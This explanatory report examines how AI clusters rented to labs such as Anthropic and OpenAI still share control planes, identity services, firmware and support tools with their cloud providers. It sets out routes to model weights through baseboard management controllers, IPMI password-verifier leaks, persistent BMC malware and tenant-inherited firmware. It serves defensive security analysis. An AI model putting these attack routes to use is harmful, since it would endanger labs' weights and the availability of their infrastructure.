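# What dedicated AI supercomputer clusters still share with the cloud provider: control planes, identity systems, firmware and support tools

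## What does a lab share when it rents a dedicated AI cluster?

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train and run those models on clusters of thousands of servers wired together so they can work on a single computation. Most of the work happens on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Amazon's Trainium that do the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. Labs often rent a cluster from a cloud provider, which builds it, runs it and reserves it for the lab under contract, as Amazon has done for Anthropic and Microsoft for OpenAI.

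An AI cluster rented to one lab is usually called "dedicated". That may be accurate for the accelerators, but it doesn't specify who operates the systems that start the servers, decide who may log in, update the servers' low-level software and repair them. A provider with many customers has good reason to run one set of these systems for all of them. Any system that serves both the dedicated cluster and other parts of the provider's cloud is shared, and someone who breaks into it elsewhere in that cloud may be able to reach the cluster through it.

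### Where the weights are

The most valuable thing on the cluster is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, explains their value by comparing what it takes to produce them with what a thief would need to run them. Producing the weights takes training data, algorithmic improvements and a great deal of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running stolen weights takes the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing that RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Those figures are for an older generation of models, but running a model still costs far less than training one.

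During training and serving, the weights exist in several places at once. The working copy is in high-bandwidth memory, which the manufacturer packages with the accelerator. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each accelerator holds a slice. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this memory also holds training data and gradients, the corrections computed at each training step. Host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor, typically holds weights as they move to or from storage. Storage holds checkpoints, saved copies from which training can resume after a failure. A long run leaves many of them, and RAND lists forgotten checkpoints among the poorly guarded copies that an attacker might look for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends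 treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

Encryption protects some of these places better than others. RAND expects a lab to encrypt stored weights even at the lowest of its five security levels, but an accelerator has to compute on unencrypted weights. Confidential computing, hardware that isolates memory from the server's operating system and its operator, tries to confine the unencrypted copy to the chip. It does not yet achieve this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a protected environment in the main processor, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

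The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. But RAND warns that a model reduced to 4 bits per weight still performs decently, so a thief could take a smaller copy. A trillion weights take up half a terabyte at 4 bits each, compared with two terabytes at 16 bits.

### One server, from power-on to a training job

When a technician connects a new server to power, the first computer to start is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small, always-on computer on the server's board. Operators can use it to turn the server on and off, configure it and reinstall its software remotely. They reach it over a management network, separate from the network that carries customer data. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a BMC can change the server's start-up settings, apply firmware updates and control what the machine boots, independently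 of the operating system.

The control plane, the set of services that create, configure, move and delete computing resources, usually sends the command to switch on the main processor. In a typical cloud, the lab requests a server through a programming interface. The control plane then picks one, records that it is assigned to the lab, chooses the disk image and network settings, and powers it on.

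Next the boot firmware runs. Firmware is low-level software, stored in a device, that runs before or beneath the operating system. On most servers the boot firmware is UEFI, which initializes the hardware and then loads the operating system. Malicious code at this level survives wiping the system and replacing the disk. A well-protected server therefore has a root of trust, a chip or fixed code that performs the first checks, which all later checks rely on. The server can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded, for someone else to verify. Network cards, accelerators, storage controllers and the BMC also have their own firmware.

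The server now has an operating system, but it needs an identity before it can read any of the lab's data. Providers generally run one identity service for all their customers, in which each customer has an identity tenant, its own directory of users, machines and permissions. The service can give a server a managed identity, which lets it obtain short-lived access tokens without a stored password. The server uses a token to fetch the training code, the data and the latest checkpoint. Anyone who could issue such tokens could fetch them too, without access to the server.

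The accelerators communicate with one another over their own links, which in Guo and Tomlinson's example are NVLink within a rack and an InfiniBand-type network between racks. A fabric manager, software that sets up routes and partitions among these links, determines which accelerators can exchange data.

The last layer is orchestration, the software that places jobs on machines, monitors the machines' health and replaces those that fail. Two common choices are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which manages software packaged in containers. The lab may run this layer itself or buy it from the provider. The orchestration software assigns the new server part of the job, the server loads its slice of the weights into accelerator memory, and training starts.

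Guo and Tomlinson report that failures in large AI data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. The provider's staff respond with support tools, meaning remote consoles, log collectors, diagnostic programs and repair systems. A technician drains the server, tests it, perhaps replaces a part or installs new firmware, and returns it to service by much the same path it took on its first day. Servers therefore pass through the start-up path constantly throughout the run, and an attacker who controls one of the systems on that path would not have to wait long for a chance to exploit it.

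Once configured, the machines and links that do the lab's work form the data plane. Engineers separate it from the control plane partly so that a running job can continue if the services that launched it fail, a property called static stability. But given the failure rates above, a big training run that cannot get replacement servers would probably not keep running properly for long. The separation also protects the weights less than it might seem to, because the control plane determines which machines, disk images and identities can access them, even though no weights pass through it in normal operation.

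The lab and the provider draw the boundary of the control plane differently. If the lab installs Kubernetes on rented machines, it is a control plane for the lab's jobs but one more customer workload to the provider. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into zones for access, computing, storage and management, and they put node configuration, identity management and job scheduling in the management zone. These zones are grouped by function, and on a rented cluster the management zone may well have two operators, with the lab scheduling its jobs and the provider configuring the servers underneath.

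### Four meanings of "dedicated"

A provider can reserve at least four different things for a customer.

Reserved accelerators run no other customer's jobs. This removes some dangers, such as one tenant reading data that the previous tenant left in an accelerator's memory. A reserved building keeps other customers' machines, and the people who service them, off the site. A reserved network gives the lab's training traffic its own links, which may be separate cables or only software-defined links on shared cables. Reserved administration is separate from these, and means that the people, credentials and software that can start, reconfigure, update or repair the servers work only for this customer's cluster.

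Reserving the accelerators, the building and the network does not determine who administers them. A site can have a single tenant, private fiber and every chip under contract to one lab, while its baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are on a management network that the provider's operations staff reach from another city, using the same login system and firmware pipeline as the provider's other sites. An intruder who started in an unrelated part of the provider's cloud could then reach the lab's servers without crossing the lab's network. Conversely, a provider could in principle give one locked room in a shared building its own staff and tools.

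RAND's requirements for its third security level treat shared hardware and outside administration separately, though not under those names. A lab at that level must keep its weights on devices it does not share with other organizations. Any cloud it uses must have a network dedicated to sensitive data, and RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which Amazon still runs, as opposed to standard AWS. Other rules cover administration. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security that matches the lab's own. Taken literally, the ban on third-party access is hard to reconcile with a rented cluster on which the provider can reinstall any server. RAND also requires that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. A lab can count its own employees toward that limit but would struggle to count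 the provider's engineers who could reach the weights through firmware.

Providers have reasons to keep administrative control. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data center operators, in which the operators must defend against malicious code and attacks by tenants. A provider that handed over its firmware and management network would be trusting the customer not to damage hardware that may later go to someone else.

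### Copied, altered or stopped

Someone who gained control of a system on the server's path could copy the weights, alter the weights or the code around them, or stop the work. Security engineers call protection against these confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the standard by Thiergart and colleagues aims for all three. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and explicitly excludes integrity and availability. This makes it an incomplete guide to shared systems, because stopping a cluster often takes far less access than stealing from it.

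Theft can go unnoticed, and the lab cannot take back a stolen copy. Alteration is harder to reason about. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which Rowhammer-style attacks, which corrupt memory by disturbing neighboring cells, substantially reduced the accuracy of models running on GPUs. They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. This can happen without an attacker, so a lab that found strange numbers in a run might have trouble telling sabotage from bad hardware. Stopping the work is simpler. Someone can switch servers off through their BMCs, cancel an identity or withdraw a network route. Encryption does not prevent this, but checkpoints help if the same person cannot delete them.

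A system's exposure therefore depends on what an attacker who controlled it could read, change or stop, and on how hard it is to gain that control.

### Attackers and security levels

Most writers on the subject use RAND's scales to describe how difficult an attack is. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. It also defined five "operational capacities" for attackers (OC1 to OC5) and had experts rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each capacity. From these ratings it derived five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is a set of measures that should hold against an attacker of the same number, so SL3 should hold against an OC3 attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions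 in full.

| Attacker | Comparable effort | Budget, up to | Starting position | Level meant to resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider's access | SL3 |
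| OC4, standard operation by a leading state | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operation by a top state | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

The definition of OC3 covers insiders within the organization. An engineer at the cloud provider may have comparable access but works for another company and is not subject to the lab's own vetting.

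RAND sorts its attack vectors by method, not by who runs the system under attack. Several of them concern infrastructure that a renting lab does not run. The supply chain category includes attacks through "services and equipment the organization uses" and through vendors with access to its information. RAND's examples include ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed the takeover of customers' accounts, and Storm-0558, in which intruders used a stolen key to forge login tokens. Another vector is theft of a secret that undermines a whole protocol "even if that secret does not belong to the victim", such as a manufacturer's key for signing firmware. Flaws in access control also belong on this list when the provider runs the access control system, as does physical access to servers when the provider guards the building.

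RAND's experts largely agreed in their estimates for ordinary digital break-ins, but their estimates for supply chain and physical attacks varied widely. The scores also assume a victim with only SL1 protections, and RAND wrote its measures for labs to carry out themselves. The scores therefore deserve less weight than the categories when applied to the provider's half of a rented cluster.

The vocabulary has still spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that uses "RAND OC3 groups" as a benchmark for likely thieves and recommends security level 4 (SL4) for models that reach a threshold for automating AI research. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026) lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and an SL5 "overlay", a set of additions to existing government controls.

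RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could construct SL5 facilities for serving trained models with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which also covers training, calls for a network with no external connections. A cluster on such a network could not get its configuration, login tokens or updates from the provider's wider cloud in the usual way.

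## How separate are the known clusters from their providers' clouds?

Amazon and Microsoft describe their largest AI clusters as parts of their clouds, not as networks with no external connections. Their announcements give plenty of detail on chips, cables and cooling but very little on who can log in to a server's BMC or sign its firmware. For those layers, the best available answer is often an inference from how the provider's services normally work.

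### Project Rainier

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built the Project Rainier cluster for Anthropic. Amazon calls it an "EC2 UltraCluster of Trainium2 UltraServers". EC2, or Elastic Compute Cloud, is the service AWS customers in general use to rent virtual computers. An UltraServer consists of four physical servers with 16 Trainium2 chips each, and fast links called NeuronLinks connect the 64 chips. AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. When Amazon announced in October 2025 that Rainier was fully operational, the cluster had nearly half a million chips in several US data centers.

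According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), a profile of the Indiana site by a research group that tracks AI computing, 18 buildings were running there in October 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Together they have about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment and computing capacity equal to about 818,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, up from 300,000 a year earlier. If every chip is a Trainium2, that implies roughly 1.3 million chips. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and press reports. Epoch AI counted the last two buildings as running based on a rule of thumb for how long it takes to fit out a finished shell. It expects another 14 buildings in early 2028.

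The total size of Rainier is less certain. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, but that is its total, not Rainier's. Amazon names only one location, St. Joseph County, Indiana, which includes New Carlisle. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that the cluster also extends to Pennsylvania and Mississippi, citing one unnamed person.

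Amazon states that Rainier uses EC2 and EFA. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the hardware, based on an analysis of the Trainium2 server's design before the cluster was running. It describes four kinds of network. The first two, NeuronLink and EFA, carry traffic among the chips. The third connects each physical server to the rest of AWS at 100 gigabits per second through a Nitro card, an AWS-designed card that handles networking for the provider. A separate 80-gigabit link on the same server goes to Elastic Block Store, AWS's service for disks attached over the network. The fourth is the management network, to which BMCs usually connect.

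These are the parts of an ordinary AWS server with many accelerators attached. A Rainier server therefore probably starts, gets its disk image and joins a network through the same EC2 control plane that other customers use. Amazon calls the result an EC2 UltraCluster, which would be an odd name if EC2 did not manage it. However, Amazon did not explicitly state in its announcement that the control plane is shared, and AWS could run a separate copy for Anthropic.

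Amazon's announcement doesn't specify which AWS Region the cluster belongs to. A Region is a geographic group of data centers with its own copies of most control-plane services, so knowing the Region would show which copies Rainier depends on and which other customers share them. If Albergotti's source is right, the sites are hundreds of miles apart, and AWS might have attached them to one Region or several. The announcement also doesn't mention S3, Amazon's main storage service, or Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, although Anthropic must store its checkpoints and schedule its jobs.

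It is also unclear whether Anthropic has the Indiana campus to itself. Patel and colleagues expected AWS to put ordinary servers and clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on the same campus. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the AI chips there and Anthropic as the only user. Both could be right about the ordinary servers, since Epoch AI tracks AI chips and might not list other hardware. The Blackwell clusters are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's listing, but AWS may have changed its plans.

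Anthropic uses the same chip design as many other AWS customers. Amazon said in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers use the chip, Trainium, and that it handles most of the work on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon also presents its control of everything from the chip to the building as an advantage, because its engineers can find and fix a fault at any level. AWS would have little reason to maintain separate firmware for Anthropic's chips, so they probably run the same firmware as other customers' chips and receive it through the same systems. Anthropic may have more say over both than most customers, since its engineers speak almost daily with Annapurna Labs, the part of Amazon that designs the chips.

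How Anthropic uses the cluster also limits how far anyone could isolate it. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that most of the chips were serving Claude to users, and that Anthropic switched some of them to training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day. A cluster that serves the public needs a path to the internet. If the same servers switch between serving and training twice a day, the systems that assign work to them are in constant use, even when nothing needs repair.

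For now, Trainium is available only through AWS, but that may change. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Amazon is testing the chips in data centers outside AWS. A lab that bought the chips for use outside AWS could in principle run them without EC2.

### Microsoft's supercomputers for OpenAI

Microsoft's first large supercomputer for OpenAI had 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs and trained GPT-3. Microsoft announced it in May 2020, though its executives have since dated it to both 2019 and 2020. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, keeps a public record of what Microsoft has disclosed about these systems. His record lists a larger one in 2022 that trained GPT-4, and an even larger one that Microsoft was building out in 2023 and 2024. All three were supercomputers for OpenAI inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

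According to Lockwood's record, Microsoft's Eagle system ranked third in the November 2023 Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Eagle had 14,400 H100 GPUs in 1,800 servers of a standard Azure type. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, later called it a slice of the machine Microsoft was building for OpenAI's next models. So at least that slice, and presumably the rest, consisted of servers that Azure also offers to other customers.

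The other detail comes from an October 2026 eBay listing in which a dealer offered 19,200 used A100 GPUs, still in their racks. The parts list in the page's metadata included the network card that Azure puts in its own servers. Lockwood takes this as confirmation that the racks came from a Microsoft supercomputer, possibly one in Iowa. Azure controls a server's networking through such cards, so the same networking software probably controlled both the AI servers and the rest of the cloud. Neither detail shows which staff administered OpenAI's machines or which credentials they used.

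Microsoft now builds to a design called Fairwater. The first site is in Wisconsin and the second is near Atlanta. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, described the Wisconsin site as a single cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one flat network in the company's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (September 2025). The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Epoch AI expects Wisconsin to be the largest AI data center it tracks, at about 2,263 megawatts, when Microsoft completes it in 2028.

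Fairwater is purpose-built for AI, but Microsoft presents it as shared. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists the users of the combined sites as OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and "other leading AI workloads". In the same article, a Microsoft manager says that a traditional data center serves many customers, whereas Fairwater runs one complex job across all its hardware. Both statements can be true if one customer's job can fill a site, or several sites, for a while before another's takes over. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether particular halls or servers are reserved for OpenAI.

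In Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, Guthrie describes a dedicated wide-area network, the AI WAN, that joins the Fairwater sites to one another and to earlier AI supercomputers, so that Microsoft can assign work dynamically and keep the GPUs busy. He calls the aim "fungibility", meaning that any part of the fleet can take on any kind of AI work. The network runs on fiber that Microsoft has set aside for AI traffic, some of it new and some bought years ago for other purposes. It is therefore separate from Azure's ordinary traffic but shared among Microsoft's AI customers. RAND recommends a network dedicated to sensitive data at its third security level, and whether the AI WAN would qualify depends on how well Microsoft separates customers' traffic on it.

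The fungible design also makes the allocation software more valuable to an attacker. On a fleet with several customers, Microsoft has to run the system that decides which customer's work runs on which GPUs, and anyone who controlled that system could affect OpenAI's jobs and Microsoft's own. If servers move between customers, someone must also clear the accelerator memory, local disks and firmware settings each time, and a lab has to trust that this happened. Both points are inferences from the design. Microsoft has said that it moves workloads around the fleet, but not that it moves individual servers between OpenAI and Copilot.

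Storage is the best-documented tie to the wider cloud. Each GPU building has a companion building for storage and general-purpose computing. The storage software is Azure Blob Storage, which Azure's other customers also use and which Microsoft says it re-engineered for AI. OpenAI's checkpoints are probably stored there, though a lab could encrypt them with its own keys first. Fairwater's switches run SONiC, the operating system that Microsoft develops for its network switches generally, so a serious flaw in it could affect Fairwater and other parts of Azure at the same time. Guthrie also writes that the sites integrate deeply with "the broader Azure platform", which very likely includes Azure's control plane and identity service, though he doesn't name either.

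### Sharing with a competitor, and renting from a landlord

Sharing is plainer at the data centers where Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also develops the competing Grok models. In its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time. Epoch AI lists a third user there, the coding company Cursor.

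SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which suggests it operates at least some of the control plane. The filing passage does not show whether Anthropic's servers have their own management network. Either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would then need assurance that no copy of its weights remained on SpaceX's disks.

OpenAI, too, has spread its work beyond one provider, though close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 still went to Microsoft, according to reported accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates as part of the Stargate project, had reached about 824 megawatts by November 2026. Oracle, like Amazon and Microsoft, has a general-purpose cloud with many other customers,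 and it is similarly unclear how much the systems underneath OpenAI's jobs share with that cloud. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, has fewer kinds of service to share but still runs clusters for several AI companies. Size estimates and customer names don't show how Oracle or CoreWeave administers its clusters.

One company can own TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs, while another operates them. Traditionally, customers used TPUs only as a service in Google's cloud. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported lease of about $36 billion in chips, in which a financial vehicle set up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The vehicle would have no operations staff, so Google, as the chips' designer, would most likely maintain their firmware.

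Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the large clouds. In the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, it warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing it needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The warning is about commercial information, not stolen weights, but it shows that Anthropic expects its providers to learn something from running its machines.

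Anthropic's response is a program called Anthropic Direct, under which it has committed to $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases. Partners will find the land and power and manage the sites on an ongoing basis, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them, so the sites are only loosely "Anthropic's own data centers", as news reports call them. Managing the sites might mean only running the power and cooling, in which case Anthropic could run the management network itself. But it might also include replacing servers and updating their firmware, and then Anthropic would have replaced a large cloud provider with a smaller one.

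Other deals from the past year have a similar structure, often with more parties:

- Anthropic (2025) announced sites in Texas and New York with the data center company Fluidstack, "custom built for Anthropic".
- The investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund another group of US data centers for which Anthropic pays rent, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported.
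- A $35 billion contract covers a site in Nueces County, Texas, that the former cryptocurrency miner Hut 8 is developing and the cloud company Lambda will serve, according to one source in CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026).

Even when a building is custom-built, that doesn't establish who administers the servers, especially where a cloud company such as Lambda is an intermediary between the landlord and the lab.

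Anthropic has its own orchestration layer across most of these arrangements. Its prospectus describes proprietary software, built over several years, that decides which work runs on which chips at which provider. This reduces Anthropic's dependence on any single company and would help it move work away from one that failed, but it cannot prevent a provider from accessing the underlying servers.

### What is documented, layer by layer

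In the table, "documented" means that a company or named analyst has stated the point, or that it appears in a filing. "Inferred" means that the provider's usual practice makes it likely. "Not stated" means that the announcements, filings and analyses discussed above don't settle it, though a contract or technical manual might.

| Layer | Project Rainier | Fairwater | Colossus II, Anthropic's share | Anthropic Direct |
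|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Amazon owns them, Anthropic uses them (documented) | Fleet serves OpenAI, Microsoft and others (documented); reserved servers not stated | SpaceX provides part of its capacity (documented) | Anthropic leases them from partners (documented) |
| Building | Sources differ on other AWS servers at the Indiana campus | Fleet is shared (documented); use of each hall not stated | Shared with SpaceX's own training (documented) | Partners manage the sites (documented); other tenants not stated |
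| Training network | AWS's EFA, within and between sites (documented) | AI WAN, shared among AI users (documented) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Storage | Link to Elastic Block Store (documented); location of checkpoints not stated | Azure Blob Storage (documented) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Control plane | EC2 (documented); shared with other customers (inferred); Region not stated | Azure's (inferred) | SpaceX runs at least part (inferred) | Not stated |
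| Identity | AWS's general service (inferred) | Azure's general service (inferred) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Firmware | Common to other Trainium servers (inferred) | SONiC on switches (documented); servers not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Support | AWS (documented); separate staff not stated | Microsoft (inferred); separate staff not stated | SpaceX (inferred) | Partners manage sites (documented); access to servers not stated |

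## What can a baseboard management controller do to a server, and how secure is it?

The public descriptions of Rainier and Fairwater do not specify who can log in to the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Someone with a BMC login has about as much control over a server as a technician at the machine with a keyboard and a boot disk.

### A second computer on the board

*Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk by HD Moore, explains in detail how these controllers work and how they fail. Moore runs runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

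A BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. It draws power from a separate line that is live whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before the main processor and keeps running after the server is shut down. Security software on the host (the rest of the server, including its main processor and operating system) generally can't see what the BMC is doing.

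Most of a BMC's powers are ordinary features that operators use every day. An intruder with the same login gets the same features.

| Power | Ordinary use | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote console | Repair a server that no longer answers on its normal network | Watch the screen, type commands, change start-up settings |
| Virtual boot media | Install an operating system | Start the server from another disk image and read any unencrypted disk |
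| Power control | Restart a server that has hung | Interrupt a training run, repeatedly |
| Firmware updates | Fix faults | Install altered firmware, if the signature checks fail |
| Power and heat limits | Protect the hardware | Slow down the processor or its memory |
| Access to host memory, on some designs | Exchange data with the host | Read or change data while the host is using it |

Access to host memory is the most direct risk to model weights, since they usually pass through it. Moore cites two pieces of research from 2019, on HPE and Dell controllers, in which the BMC could read host memory without help from any program on the host. One team used this access on the HPE controller to recover the encryption keys of NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, from a machine it had locked. The same kind of access could in principle expose weights as the host loads them.

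Accessing host memory through a BMC is harder on newer hardware. Moore found that on common controllers from the chipmaker ASPEED, an attacker would first have to change protective settings and restart the host, and that the host's own configuration can block the access. His examples show access only to host memory, not to the memory packaged with the accelerators, which holds the working copy of the weights.

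The power and heat limits could also matter for a training run, though they look minor by comparison. According to Moore, firmware from six vendors registers the commands that change these limits at the lowest privilege level an ordinary account can have. He cautions that a device may enforce a stricter rule than the one its firmware registers. In most large training runs, the accelerators exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest, so one throttled server could hold back thousands of others.

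### How a BMC connects to the network and to the host

On some servers, the BMC has its own network port, cable and switch port, so the network team can write separate rules for it. On other servers, the BMC shares the host's network card and cable, and the rules for the host's traffic also govern access to the BMC.

The board's designer determines which arrangements are possible, often years before anyone plans the data center. On many models, an administrator can switch between them with a single command. A diagram showing a separate management network may therefore be wrong for some of the servers it covers. Moore advises operators to use the dedicated port.

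The BMC and the host are also connected inside the server, where no switch or firewall can monitor the traffic. In many designs the BMC accepts commands over these connections without a password, so someone with full administrative rights on the host can create a BMC account or reinstall the BMC's firmware. OpenBMC, the open-source BMC software that several manufacturers build on, allows this unless the operator turns on a filter.

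This trust does limited harm in a company that runs its own servers, since the same staff usually administer both the host and the controller. It is a serious problem for a provider that rents out "bare-metal" servers, which are whole physical machines without the provider's virtualization software. The customer legitimately has full rights on the host, and by default could use them to take over a controller that belongs to the provider. Moore reports that bare-metal providers disable the main internal channel for this reason.

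The BMC also exchanges messages over an internal bus with other server parts, such as the network card, the power supply and the GPU board. Moore found nothing on this bus that verifies which part sent a message. A counterfeit or compromised part could send the BMC malformed data and perhaps take control of it. Technicians in an AI cluster often replace parts, so the BMC's security also depends on where the spare parts come from.

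### Why reinstalling the host does not clean the BMC

The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are stored in a flash chip on the board, separate from the host's disk, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk doesn't change them.

Operators can't always rely on a firmware update to remove malicious code from a BMC, because the BMC itself often installs the update and reports the result. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware that had been present in HPE controllers since about 2020. It faked firmware upgrades, so an administrator would see a successful update while the old code stayed in place. It could also wipe the host's disks on command.

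In the cloud, the danger is that one customer alters a BMC and the next customer inherits it. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes the company's 2019 demonstration of this, which it named Cloudborne. Eclypsium's researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM, made a harmless one-bit change to its BMC firmware and returned the server. When they later rented the same machine, the change was still there.

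IBM responded that before giving a server to another customer, it would reinstall factory firmware on the BMC, even if the BMC reported that its firmware was up to date. It would also erase the BMC's logs and issue new passwords. IBM rated the problem as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed.

A provider that rewrites the BMC's firmware and closes the internal channel has dealt with the version of Cloudborne that Eclypsium demonstrated. But the rewriting protects the server only if the mechanism that performs it is reliable. iLOBleed shows why a provider shouldn't rely on the firmware version a BMC reports, and Supermicro, a large server maker, has had to fix its firmware signature check more than once.

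Customers can also still reach BMCs through the provider's own tools. In July 2026 OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, open-source software that cloud operators use to manage bare-metal servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could send commands to that server's BMC, although Ironic was meant to reserve some ways of doing so for system administrators.

Dedicated clusters change tenants less often than servers rented by the week, but the same question arises when a contract ends or if the provider moves servers between customers.

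### An old protocol and a new scan

Management software communicates with BMCs mainly through two standards, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) and its successor, Redfish, which uses web protocols. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes that IPMI lets an operator choose what a server boots from, and relays advice to keep BMCs on dedicated internal networks. Eclypsium wrote in an earlier report on BMC flaws that virtually all major server vendors support Redfish.

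IPMI has a weakness that vendors can't patch without departing from the standard. When someone tries to log in, the BMC sends them a password verifier, a value computed from the account's password, before they have proved who they are. Anyone who collects a verifier can test guesses against it on their own computers, where the BMC can't lock them out for wrong guesses. To compute the verifier, the BMC also has to store the password in a recoverable form, whereas a well-designed login system stores only a one-way hash of it. The researcher Dan Farmer published a description of the problem in 2013.

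In an internet-wide scan, Moore found 40,634 hosts that responded to IPMI requests, and 24,129 of them (59.4%) still returned a password verifier to anyone who requested one. A later slide in the same talk lists 50,945 responding hosts, and he doesn't explain the difference. He also found that 18.7% of the 40,634 had the setting that allows login with an empty username, though this group may overlap with the first.

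A May 2026 scan by another research group, Lava, produced a similar result to Moore's. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of 36,872 exposed interfaces, about 67%, disclosed a verifier.

Attackers who have a verifier must still guess the password, and guessing would fail against a long random one, so these figures are an upper limit on how many of the machines attackers could enter this way. According to btw.media, Lava matched common passwords to 2,340 of the responses it collected from named accounts.

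These are also machines left reachable from the public internet. The scans are not a sample of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's fleets, and they probably include few of those companies' BMCs. Lava did find two exposed BMCs on modern Supermicro servers at a GPU provider, which btw.media doesn't name. The researchers worked out the factory passwords but did not log in, and the provider later fixed the exposure.

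Moore's second sample, of 130,448 management devices on companies' internal networks, is more relevant to a closed data center. Of the 72,996 that answered IPMI, about 85% returned a verifier, clearly more than on the internet. Moore partly attributes the difference to survivorship, which presumably means that the weakest machines on the internet don't last long there. Machines behind a firewall don't face that pressure, and their owners may leave them unpatched for years. This sample doesn't cover the hyperscalers either, but it is a reason not to assume that an isolated BMC is well maintained.

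### How Moore found 123 flaws

The scan measured known weaknesses. To find new ones, Moore collected 282 versions of BMC firmware from 40 vendors and examined them largely with language models. He used the models to unpack the firmware, translate its machine code into readable form, propose flaws and then try to refute those proposals. The work used 38 billion tokens over one month, half of them for large-scale measurement and only about 5% for the unpacking and analysis.

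The models were useful, but their results varied. Moore gave the same piece of HPE firmware to eight of them and tracked 12 problems in it. All eight models found six of the problems, and two others were each found by only one model. Some models described security checks that weren't in the code. His team recorded 396 failed experiments.

He ended with 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Nine of the findings were critical and 14 were high in severity. He ran live tests on nine physical servers from two vendors, so many of the other findings presumably rest on reading the code or running the firmware in emulation.

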